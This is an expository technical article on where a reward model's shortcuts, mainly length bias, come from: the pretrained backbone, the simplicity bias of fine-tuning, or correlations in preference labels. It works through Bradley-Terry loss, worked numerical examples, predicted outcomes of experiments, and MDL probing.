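# Whether a reward model's shortcuts come from pretraining or from preference fine-tuning

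## How a reward model is built and where its cues can come from

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to give an answer to a prompt a single numerical score that stands in for human preference. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a language model trained on raw text into an assistant. During RLHF, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to write high-scoring answers. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several sampled answers and to filter training data.

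Errors in the score therefore carry over into the assistant. One common error is a shortcut, where the score follows an easily detected property of an answer, such as its length, whether or not the answer is good. The shortcut may come from the language model the developers started from, from the way fine-tuning works, or from the human judgements in the training data. These sources are hard to tell apart, mostly because of how developers build reward models.

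### From language model to score

A reward model starts from a backbone, a language model that has already gone through pretraining (learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text) and usually also instruction tuning (learning to imitate good replies to requests). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the classic recipe, in which the reward model starts from the instruction-tuned checkpoint. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, also starts from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters.

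As a language model reads a text it computes a hidden state at each token, a long vector of numbers that summarises what it has read so far. An output layer normally converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. For a reward model, developers swap this layer for a reward head, usually a single linear layer that converts the final hidden state into a score:

$$r(x, y) = w^\top h_{\text{last}} + b$$

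Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $h_{\text{last}}$ is the hidden state at the last token, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights of the head. The head typically starts from random values, as it does in *CRISP* (2026), a project on culturally appropriate replies. The scores are therefore arbitrary at the first training step, but the hidden state already holds a great deal of information about the text. Any of it that the head can use was there before any training on human preferences.

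The training data consist of preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, of which a rater has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that the chosen answer wins to $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then lowers the negative logarithm of that probability:

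$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −0.8 and the loss rises to about 1.17. If the scores are equal, the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss approaches zero as the chosen answer's score rises further above the rejected answer's.

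This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss. Adding a constant to both scores therefore changes nothing, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A test for length reliance should therefore compare long and short answers to the same prompt, because a raw correlation between length and score across prompts also reflects differences in the constants. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, has size $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$ with respect to the gap. This is about 0.31 for the correctly ordered pair above and 0.69 for the reversed one. When a cue already lets the model order a pair correctly by a wide margin, the gradient is small and the model learns little else from that pair.

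According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers most commonly train a reward model for only one pass over the preference data, to avoid overfitting.

### Which weights change

The cheapest method freezes the backbone and trains only the head. In *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, the backbone is a frozen Llama-3.2-1B and the head is a small network with one hidden layer and about a million trainable parameters, which the training fits on 8,000 preference pairs. If the head is linear, the method reduces to something very simple. The constant $b$ cancels, and the gap becomes

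$$r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} = w^\top \big(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

which makes the whole procedure a logistic regression on differences between hidden states. Such a model can use a cue only if the frozen backbone already lays it out along some direction in the hidden state.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) goes further by leaving each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adding a trainable correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The rank, the shared inner dimension of $B$ and $A$, limits how complex the correction can be. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million entries, while a rank-32 correction to it has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, or about 3% as many. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained their own reward models this way at rank 32 in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. The recipe in *Towards Robust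 Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) combines a LoRA adapter in the backbone with a reward head that trains without restriction.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in both backbone and head. *CRISP* does this with two Qwen3 backbones, of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

People sometimes use "reward-head simplicity bias" to mean that fine-tuning picks up easy cues. The phrase fits when the backbone is frozen and only the head learns, but it is loose for LoRA and full fine-tuning, which also change the backbone. Training can then make a cue easier or harder to read while the head is learning to use it. As a result, a shortcut in the finished model may be mostly in the backbone's altered representations, with the head doing little more than reading it off.

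### Length as a cue and as a proxy

A cue is a property of an answer that a reward model could use to score it, such as length, list format or correctness. A cue becomes a proxy when the reward model relies on it even though it is not what the developers wanted raters to reward. Length will be the running example.

A positive correlation between length and score is weak evidence of a fault in a reward model, because longer answers are sometimes better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers things like correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information it holds. With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But when the researchers pasted the same answer three times in a row, making it much longer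 without adding information, its win rate fell below that of the original. Their judges were prompted language models, with no reward head and no Bradley-Terry training, so the result does not carry over directly to reward models. Still, it shows that some of the correlation between length and score may exist because longer answers give the reader more information.

Reliance on length is an error only when the score changes with length while quality stays the same. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests for this using a set of grade-school maths problems, each with a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a verbose correct answer (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). The study measured how often a reward model ranks each correct version above the incorrect answer. Both versions are right, so an unbiased reward model should do equally well with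 either. None of the five models tested did. An older model favoured verbosity, while several newer ones penalised it. "Length reliance" therefore has to include bias against long answers as well as bias towards them.

The same caution applies to the training data. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) note in *DynaCF* that a longer chosen answer does no harm by itself if the reward model would still rank it first after its surface features were neutralised.

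### Three places a proxy can come from

**The inherited prior** is whatever in the backbone favours one cue over another before preference fine-tuning. It has two parts, which are easy to confuse but need different measurements.

Salience is how easily a cue can be read from the backbone's representations. Length appears to be very salient. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had language models write one-sentence summaries and trained a small network to predict, from the internal state at each token, how many tokens the model had written so far. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best predictions used the attention output of the second layer and explained 99% of the variance. Predictions from the last layer's output, which is closer to what a reward head would read, explained 85% to 92%, depending on the prompt. Nobody had trained the model to make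 this count readable. However, the summaries were short, and the chat model had already been through RLHF, so the experiment does not isolate pretraining.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much is Left?* that a purely linear probe can estimate how many tokens a model still has to write. This supports the general point that models track length, but it doesn't identify the cue that a reward head would use, because a reward model scores finished answers, which always have zero tokens left.

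Disposition means that the backbone's own output probabilities already favor or disfavor a cue. Christian and colleagues asked Llama and Gemma, the open model families from Meta and Google, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the probabilities the models gave to possible one-word answers. Llama ranked words of agency, like "freedom" and "success", higher than Gemma did, and words of communion, like "love" and "friends", lower. This difference appeared in both the purely pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions, and it also appears in reward models built on the two families.

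A feature can be salient in the backbone without the backbone favouring it. For example, a backbone can represent length almost perfectly and be neutral about whether long answers are better, in which case the preference data decide the direction. A disposition already has a direction, but developers discard the output layer that produced the backbone's probabilities, so the disposition survives only if the hidden state carries it in a form that the new head picks up. Raw probabilities are a poor measure of a disposition towards length, because the probability of a whole text shrinks with every added token, which nearly always makes the backbone look as if it favours short answers.

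**The simplicity bias of fine-tuning** is the tendency of training to rely on the easiest cue to use among those that fit the data. Research on gradient-based training has repeatedly found that networks learn simple functions first and more complicated ones later, if at all. Counting words is simpler than checking an argument, so on this account a reward model would come to favour length even if the backbone had no preference for long answers. But how easy a cue is to use depends on how the backbone represents it. A linear head can use a cue that lies along a single clean direction more easily than one scattered over many features, so salience and simplicity bias can describe the same process. Disposition is easier to distinguish from simplicity bias.

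The most ordinary source of a reward model's cues is correlation in the labels. If raters chose the longer answer in 60 of every 100 pairs, the model can lower its loss by giving some weight to length. This is true whether the raters preferred length itself or the longer answers were really better, because the labels are the same in both cases.

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, argue for this source with a different cue. They put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of otherwise identical answers to legal questions. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B scored the "woman" version higher about 90% of the time. Seven backbones, from 350 million to 13 billion parameters, all showed a sizeable prefix effect after training on the same data, and the researchers conclude that the models probably learned it from that data. This is reasonable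 but not certain, because the backbones could also have picked up the same bias from pretraining on similar web text.

### When the data leave the choice open

Even when preference labels are correct, a reward model can learn a proxy that correlates with them if the labels don't rule it out. This is called underspecification, a term that *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies to any training procedure that can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but behave very differently once deployed. For reward models, it means that several scoring rules fit the preference data equally well but differ on new inputs.

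In an invented preference pair, the chosen answer to a maths question is correct and 40 words long, and the rejected answer is wrong and 15 words long. One rule scores an answer by dividing its word count by 25, and another gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both rules score the chosen answer exactly 1 point higher, so a reward model could fit this pair equally well with either rule.

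| Pair | Gap under the length rule | Gap under the correctness rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training: correct, 40 words (chosen), against wrong, 15 words | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| New: correct, 15 words, against wrong, 40 words | 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Both rules produce a gap of 1 on the training pair and the same loss, about 0.31. Any weighted average of the two does the same, so infinitely many rules fit the pair equally well. On the new pair, the length rule picks the wrong answer. The training pair alone could not have prevented this error, but adding a second one like the pair in the bottom row would have. Preference datasets vary in how many such pairs they contain.

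Underspecification means that the preference data are consistent with more than one rule. The inherited prior and simplicity bias determine which of these rules the model learns, so underspecification is not a further source of proxies. In practice, the rules can differ considerably. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that were almost equally accurate on held-out preference pairs but scored the answers of a newly trained assistant differently.

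How to remove a proxy depends on its source. If the proxy is a prior inherited from the backbone, it makes sense to try another backbone. If it comes from a correlation in the labels, the model needs different data, such as the augmented examples that Kumar and colleagues add to weaken the effect of their prefixes. If fine-tuning itself favours the easy cue, the training method needs to change. Liu and colleagues, for instance, give less weight during training to pairs whose score gap shifts when they neutralise the surface features of the chosen answer.

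## What each account predicts

The explanation that "the model took the easy cue" fits almost any length bias, whether it came from pretraining or preference fine-tuning. We can only tell these sources apart if each account is specific enough for an experiment to contradict it, so it helps to start with the strongest form of each, even where the evidence already shows that form to be too strong.

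### The accounts in their strongest form

In the strongest version of the inherited-prior account, the backbone determines which proxy a reward model will use, and preference fine-tuning only brings it out. Two backbones fine-tuned on the same preference pairs should then rely on different proxies, and measurements taken before fine-tuning should predict the difference. The best evidence for this concerns value words rather than length. Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma backbone on the same set of about 77,000 pairs with identical settings. The two reward models ranked words of agency and communion differently, and the gap was largest at the start of training. It narrowed over the first few thousand steps, levelled off about a third of the way through, and never closed. The narrowing is evidence against the strongest version because it means the preference data were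 making the two models more alike.

In its strongest form, the simplicity-bias account predicts that the backbone doesn't matter, because the model learns to use only the simplest cue that predicts the labels. The classic evidence comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, in which Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets where every input was a list of numbers. A single threshold on one of the numbers separated the two classes. The other numbers also predicted the class, but the classes alternated in five or seven bands along each of them, so a classifier needed four or six thresholds to use one. Networks trained on these data used only the single-threshold number, and scrambling all the others left their predictions unchanged.

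The networks relied on the simple number even when it predicted the class less accurately than the banded numbers. In one dataset, the simple number could predict the class 95% of the time, while each banded number could predict it every time. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on new data. With the simple number removed, the same networks learned the banded numbers and reached 100%.

If length is like the single-threshold number and correctness is like the banded ones, a reward model should ignore correctness almost entirely. However, these networks started from random weights, so they had no pretrained representation, and the experimenters designed the data so that some features were simpler than others. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier work relied on semi-synthetic datasets because nobody had a general, rigorous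 definition of a feature. The paper supplies one for networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than language models.

On the label-correlation account, a reward model gives length the weight that the preference pairs justify, and any backbone that can represent the competing cues would end up with the same weight. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an irrelevant cue can gain weight. The chosen answers may be longer on average, or differences in length may correlate with differences in real quality, so that length picks up some of quality's predictive power. Both are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so even unlimited data from that distribution would not remove them. The analysis concerns direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. But it uses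 the same logistic loss and assumes fixed features, which makes it close to a linear head on a frozen backbone.

According to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), the underlying reason is that gradient updates do not separate the part of the training signal that made the task learnable from the part that merely correlated with it.

The label-correlation account predicts how much weight a model should give a cue, so researchers can test it by comparing the model with a statistically optimal classifier. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison using images of water birds and land birds. The bird itself predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds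 in front of the wrong background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have, which means the network relied on the background more than the labels justified.

The fourth account combines elements of the others. It holds that a reward model tends to learn features that are simple relative to its inherited representation, and that the preference data determine how much of this tendency remains after fine-tuning. Hermann and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks were trained on images with two equally predictive features. The networks typically came to represent the feature that was easier to decode with a linear readout before training.

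Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2. They varied the share of training examples that contradicted an irrelevant cue. The model needed more of these examples when the correct cue was harder to read. Across three tasks, the share it needed before it did well where the irrelevant cue misled rose from 1% to 5% to 50%. They trained the model to write text, so the result applies to reward models only by analogy.

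The combined view is too flexible to predict anything unless someone measures, before fine-tuning begins, how easily each cue can be read from the backbone. Without that measurement, one can explain a reward model's reliance on any cue by saying afterwards that the cue must have been easy to read.

### A worked example with two cues

A small model shows how salience and correlation interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers. The backbone is frozen, and for each preference pair the difference between the two hidden states is

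$$h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} = a\,s\,u + b\,t\,v$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The number $s$ is $+1$ if the chosen answer is the longer one and $-1$ if it is the shorter one, and $t$ is $+1$ if the chosen answer is correct and $-1$ if it is incorrect. Length has salience $a$ and correctness has salience $b$. The chosen answer is the longer one with probability $p$ and, independently, the correct one with probability $q$.

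A linear head with weights $w_u$ and $w_v$ along the two directions gives a score gap of $(a w_u)s + (b w_v)t$. The quantities in brackets are the influences of length and correctness on the score. Suppose that both weights start at zero. Every gap is then zero, and each pair pulls the weights towards half its own difference vector. Averaged over the data, a gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

$$w_u = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,a(2p-1), \qquad w_v = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,b(2q-1)$$

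Multiplying these weights by $a$ and $b$ gives the influences, which are in the ratio $a^2(2p-1)$ to $b^2(2q-1)$. Salience is squared because a more salient cue makes its weight grow faster and also makes each unit of weight count for more. If $a=3$, $b=1$, $p=0.6$ and $q=0.8$, the ratio is 1.8 to 0.6, or 3 to 1 in favour of length, even though correctness is clearly the better guide.

Training to convergence reverses this. Being longer multiplies the odds that an answer is chosen by $p/(1-p) = 1.5$, and being correct multiplies them by $q/(1-q) = 4$. The logistic loss is lowest when the score gap equals the logarithm of the combined odds, so the influences settle at $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$ for length and $\ln 4 = 1.39$ for correctness. These values don't depend on $a$ or $b$, because the head can make up for a faint cue with a larger weight. When a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong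 one, the correct answer scores 0.98 higher. This corresponds to a 73% probability of being chosen, which matches how often the correct answer is chosen in such pairs in the data.

In a third case, the longer answer in every training pair is also the correct one. Every difference vector then points along $3u+v$ or against it, so every gradient step moves the weights along that line. The influences stay in the ratio $a^2$ to $b^2$, or 9 to 1, however long training continues.

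| Situation | Influence of length : correctness | Higher score when the cues conflict |
|---|---|---|
| After one gradient step | 3 : 1 | long, wrong answer |
| At convergence, no regularisation | 0.41 : 1.39 | short, correct answer |
| Cues always agree in training | 9 : 1 | long, wrong answer |

So the more salient cue dominates early in training and wherever the data don't distinguish between the cues, but informative data can override salience. The fainter the other cue, the longer this early phase lasts. With a learning rate of 0.1 and all the data used in every step, correctness overtakes length after about 15 steps. If $b$ were a third as large, it would take about nine times as many. A real backbone probably represents some aspects of correctness far more faintly than length, and developers usually train for only one pass over the data. A reward model may therefore have converged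 on the salient cues while it is still in the early phase for the faint ones.

The exact powers of $a$ and $b$ are less reliable than the direction of the effect, because the calculation above assumes plain gradient descent. Christian and colleagues, for example, trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight.

With regularisation, here a penalty on large weights, salience still matters at convergence. Under a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_u^2 + w_v^2)$, a given amount of influence incurs nine times the penalty through correctness as through length, because the fainter cue needs a weight three times as large and the penalty squares it. In the example, the two cues have equal influence at $\lambda \approx 0.82$. Length has more influence than correctness under any stronger penalty, and the ratio between them approaches 3 to 1 as the penalty grows.

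Scatter in the hidden states has a similar effect. The example assumes that every pair with the same $s$ and $t$ has exactly the same difference vector, which no real backbone would produce. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed a linear network trained with squared loss on examples that fall into groups. When the group averages are perpendicular, the converged output at the average of a group has size

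$$\frac{\pi m^2}{\sigma^2 + \pi m^2}$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of the data, $m$ is the length of its average vector, and $\sigma^2$ is the scatter of examples around their group averages. With no scatter this equals 1 for every group, however small or faint. With a scatter of 1, a group with $\pi m^2 = 9$ gets 0.9 and a group with $\pi m^2 = 1$ gets only 0.5. The scatter sits where a penalty on the weights would sit in the same formula. The claim that salience stops mattering at convergence therefore holds only for a clean representation and an unregularised head.

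The example also leaves out disposition, because the head starts at zero and correctness has a direction of its own. Suppose that the backbone's internal estimate of correctness mixes in some length, so that the second term becomes $b(t + cs)v$, and that the data are balanced so that length predicts nothing ($p=0.5$). The first step still puts weight on $v$, because $v$ predicts the labels. After that step, length gets $c$ times the influence of correctness, or half as much if $c=0.5$. An unregularised head could later cancel this with a negative weight on $u$. Unlike salience, which can only amplify a correlation that exists in the data, a disposition can produce a length effect without one.

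### When the backbone changes too

LoRA and full fine-tuning also change $a$ and $b$, so a simple extension of the example treats them as two more trainable numbers. The gradient for $a$ is then proportional to the head's weight $w_u$, and the gradient for $b$ to $w_v$. After the first step the two weights happen to be equal, since $3 \times 0.2 = 1 \times 0.6$, but correctness predicts the labels better, so the first change to $b$ is three times that to $a$. Training the backbone thus helps the fainter cue catch up when that cue predicts the labels better, but not when the cues always agree. In that case, in the limit of very small steps, $a$ and $b$ grow by the same factor and the influences stay at 9 to 1.

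*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) covers the extreme case in which pretraining has not produced a needed feature. The pretrained network has learned all but one of the features the new task requires. If its output layer learns much faster than its hidden layer, fine-tuning can find the missing feature and leave the old ones in place. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the input dimension and does not depend on how many features the network already has.

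Early in fine-tuning, though, the output weights on the old features compensate for the feature the network has not yet learned, and they reach their proper values only as the network learns it. If the same happened in a reward model, it would rely on length in place of a quality its backbone could not yet represent, then shift to that quality once the backbone could represent it. The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs, perpendicular features and squared loss, so it shows that such a recovery is possible, but not that it happens in reward models.

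How strongly the pretrained features steer the outcome depends on settings that developers rarely think of as sources of bias. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, solved the case of diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature passes through one hidden weight and one output weight. Many solutions fit the fine-tuning data, and training picks the one with the smallest penalty. In one limit the penalty is

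$$\sum_i \frac{\beta_i^2}{|\beta_i^{\text{pre}}|}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the weight that the fine-tuned network gives to feature $i$ and $\beta_i^{\text{pre}}$ is the weight it had after pretraining. A feature that mattered in pretraining is cheap to use again. This is a precise version of "simple relative to the inherited representation", and it has the same form as the penalty in the two-cue example.

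In other limits the penalty does not depend on the pretrained weights. It becomes either the sum of the absolute values of the new weights, which favours solutions with few features, or their Euclidean size, which does not. In a region between these limits, training both reuses pretrained features and favours a small number of them, but Anguita and colleagues prove that it cannot do both fully. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) had earlier described this kind of fine-tuning, which relies on a sparse subset of the pretrained features. A reward model in that region might drop the fainter cue almost completely instead of keeping it at a ninth of the influence.

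The starting scale of the output layer helps determine which of these cases applies. If it is very large, the learned solution no longer depends on pretraining. The reward head is a new output layer, so two reward models fine-tuned from the same backbone on the same pairs could inherit different amounts from it if their heads were initialised differently. Anguita and colleagues found the predicted kind of effect in an image network pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two others, but they did not control how much the two tasks' features overlapped.

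Frozen and trained backbones also differ in nonlinearity, because training only the reward head fits a linear model, while training the backbone also adjusts nonlinear layers. Hermann and colleagues gave networks two features that both predicted the label 90% of the time and made one of them larger in the input. Linear models were nearly unbiased, as the convergence row of the table would suggest. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units made a network over-rely on the larger feature, and deeper networks did so more. When the difference in size was large enough, networks could rely more on the larger feature even if it was less predictive. In their theory for wide two-layer networks with ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), the network leans towards the feature with the larger $a^2\mu^2$, where $a$ is the feature's size and $\mu$ rises with how well it predicts the label.

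Few studies directly compare head-only and full fine-tuning. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a project on predicting which demographic groups believe misinformation, removed shortcut features from the inputs and counted how often the predicted label changed. The label almost never changed when only the head was trained. It changed somewhat more often after full fine-tuning, most notably 11% of the time for a Qwen model on one test set. This is only weak evidence that training more weights increases reliance on shortcuts, because the task is classification and involved little shortcut reliance to begin with.

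### Two meanings of "simple"

Whether simplicity bias competes with the inherited prior depends on what "simple" means. It can mean that a cue is easy to compute from the text, as with length, since a few lines of code can count words. It can also mean that the reward head needs little further computation to use the cue once the backbone has processed the text.

The two orderings often disagree. A short program cannot tell whether an answer sounds polite, but a language model may well represent politeness along a single direction. Conversely, a program can easily count the spaces in a text, but of the tasks that Cruz and colleagues compared, the one built on a whitespace count needed the most contradicting examples, because that cue was harder to extract from GPT-2's representations than the competing one.

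Shah and colleagues defined simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that a classifier has to draw through the raw input, which is close to measuring simplicity in the text. By that definition, the cues have the same order of simplicity for every backbone. The account is therefore wrong if two backbones learn different proxies from the same preference pairs, so it is a real rival to the inherited prior.

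If a shortcut's simplicity is measured relative to the backbone's representation, it depends on the backbone. The simplicity account is then no longer distinct from the salience account, and only disposition remains a separate hypothesis. A difference between two backbones would fit both simplicity and salience, so it would not be evidence for one over the other.

The 2020 experiments used networks with random initial weights, so they had no pretrained representation against which to measure simplicity. In the theory of Anguita and colleagues, the penalty depends on the pretrained weights, so the same cue can carry a small penalty for one pretrained network and a large one for another. Anyone who cites the 2020 results to argue that preference fine-tuning creates a length bias regardless of the backbone is extending them to a case the experiments did not test.

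### Predictions for six manipulations

The table uses "simplicity bias" in the text sense, since only that version is a separate account. Its predictions are for the case where length is the proxy and only the manipulation varies.

| Manipulation | Inherited prior | Simplicity bias | Label correlation | Combined view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the backbone | Length reliance changes as measurements on the backbones predict | No change | No change if both backbones can represent the competing cues | Changes with relative salience, mostly where the data leave the choice open |
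| Change the pretraining seed | Changes if chance in pretraining affected salience or disposition | No change | No change | Follows any measured change in salience |
| Add preference data from the same source | Differences between backbones persist | Reliance persists while length predicts the labels | Settles at the level that the labels justify | Starts away from that level and moves towards it |
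| Balance length in the data | A disposition leaves an effect; salience alone leaves none | Moves to the next simplest predictive cue | Disappears | Moves to the next most salient predictive cue; a disposition may leave an effect |
| Start from random weights | Inherited part disappears | Persists | Persists at the same level, if the network can learn both cues | Moves to cues that are easy for an untrained network |
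| Make a hard cue salient by further pretraining | Moves towards that cue | No change | No change at convergence | Moves towards that cue, most where it and length agree in training |

No single row separates all four accounts. Swapping the backbone can refute the strongest forms of simplicity bias and label correlation, but a difference between backbones would fit both the inherited prior and the combined view. To separate those two, an experiment must also vary the data. The combined view predicts that the gap between two backbones will shrink as the share of pairs in which length and correctness disagree goes up, while the strongest inherited-prior account predicts no change. The results of Christian and colleagues fit the combined view a little better, because the gap between Llama and Gemma faded once training used about 100,000 pairs or more, but their exploratory runs with Qwen backbones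 still showed a gap at that size.

A null result in the pretraining-seed row would rule out chance in pretraining as the source of the shortcut, but the pretraining corpus would remain a possible source. Backbones pretrained with different seeds are trained on the same text, so they may learn to represent length equally well. The reward models would then agree even if the inherited prior were the whole explanation.

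The effect of adding data depends largely on which pairs are added. In the worked example, more pairs with the same $p$ and $q$ bring length's influence closer to 0.41, never to zero. Lowering that limit requires a different kind of pair. Moya and colleagues study ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the irrelevant cue and have a randomly chosen winner. In the example, adding one tie whose answers differ in length for every ordinary pair would cut length's converged influence from 0.41 to about 0.16.

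Balancing the pairs so that long answers win exactly half of them keeps length from predicting the winner on average, but correctness may still be harder to judge in long answers than in short ones. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can do harm even with balanced groups and no obvious shortcut, because one group is more complex for the model than another. A reward model trained on balanced pairs could therefore judge short answers more accurately than long ones, and comparing only average scores would not reveal this.

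The random-weights row has the most serious confound. In Boursier and Flammarion's setting, a model starting from pretrained weights could learn the missing feature from too few examples for a model starting from random weights to learn the task. A language model trained from scratch on 80,000 preference pairs would barely learn to process text, let alone check an argument. If it relied on length, that might only be because length was the one cue it could learn. The comparison is informative only if the randomly initialized network can learn the competing cue when length is absent. Shah and colleagues ran a control of this kind by removing the simple number from their data.

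Further pretraining comes closest to testing the two meanings of "simple" against each other, because it changes how easily a cue can be extracted from the backbone without changing the cue's complexity in the text. But training on texts that display a cue may also teach the backbone to favour it. An experimenter would need texts in which the cue is informative but appears equally often with good and bad answers, and would have to check afterwards that the cue's salience had changed but the backbone's disposition to favour it had not.

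## Measuring how easily the backbone reveals a cue before fine-tuning

The combined view requires measuring how easily a cue can be read from the backbone before fine-tuning. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier, often linear, trained on the frozen model's hidden states to predict whether a text has some property. If a probe can separate long answers from short ones, the hidden states carry information about length. But the probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how salient length is.

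### Description length instead of accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, showed that a probe can reach high accuracy by memorising labels. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. One probe learned to predict each word's part of speech. Another learned a control task in which each word in the vocabulary was assigned a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not represent these labels because they were drawn at random after its training, so the second probe could succeed only by memorising them. On the embedding layer, it was still more accurate than the first, at 96.3% against 93.7%. With about 950,000 labelled words to train on, a large probe has plenty of opportunity to memorise.

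Their alternative is to count bits. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states of $n$ answers, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them as cheaply as possible. They agree beforehand on a type of probe and on how to train it. The sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels at the price of guessing, which is $\log_2 K$ bits per label when there are $K$ classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability 0.9 costs $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.15$ bits, a label at 0.5 costs a full bit, and a label at 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and go on to the next block. The total cost of this scheme, known as online coding, is

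$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $x$ stands for the hidden states, $y$ for the labels, $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ are the ends of the blocks, and $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. $L$ estimates the minimum description length (MDL) of the labels given the hidden states. It is small when the probe predicts well after seeing few examples, so it reflects the effort of learning as well as the final quality. A cue with a low MDL is highly extractable.

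Here is an example with invented numbers. Each cue has 1,000 labelled answers, half with the cue and half without, so encoding the labels by guessing would take 1,000 bits.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Length: bits per label | Length: bits | Correctness: bits per label | Correctness: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.95 | 95 |
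| 201–400 | first 200 | 0.15 | 30 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–1,000 | first 400 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.3 | 180 |
| Total | | | 220 | | 515 |

The length probe's codelength is less than half the correctness probe's, because the length probe needed far fewer examples. Accuracy would not show this difference if both probes reached 97% after training on all 1,000 answers. Some researchers report compression instead of codelength. Compression is the number of bits needed to encode the labels by guessing, divided by the probe's codelength, and it is 4.5 for length and 1.9 for correctness.

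On ELMo's embedding layer, the real part-of-speech labels took 173,000 bits to encode, and the random labels took 302,000. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings. Codelength ranked the two tasks correctly in all ten, while accuracy did so in only two.

Applying the method to a reward model requires labelled answers in which only one cue varies. Length and correctness give four groups of answers: long and correct, long and wrong, short and correct, and short and wrong. A probe measures length alone if it separates long wrong answers from short wrong ones, and correctness alone if it separates long correct answers from long wrong ones. The two datasets should be the same size and evenly split between their labels, because codelength grows with the number of labelled answers and a probe can compress lopsided labels without using the hidden states.

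The probe should read the hidden state at the last token, because the reward head receives nothing else. If training will also change the backbone, earlier layers are worth probing too. In ELMo, a middle layer gave the shortest code for parts of speech, and fine-tuning could in principle carry such information forward to the head. A preference loss compares two answers, so the probe would imitate reward training more closely if it took the difference between the hidden states of two answers to the same prompt and learned to predict which answer is longer.

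### Extractability and evidence together

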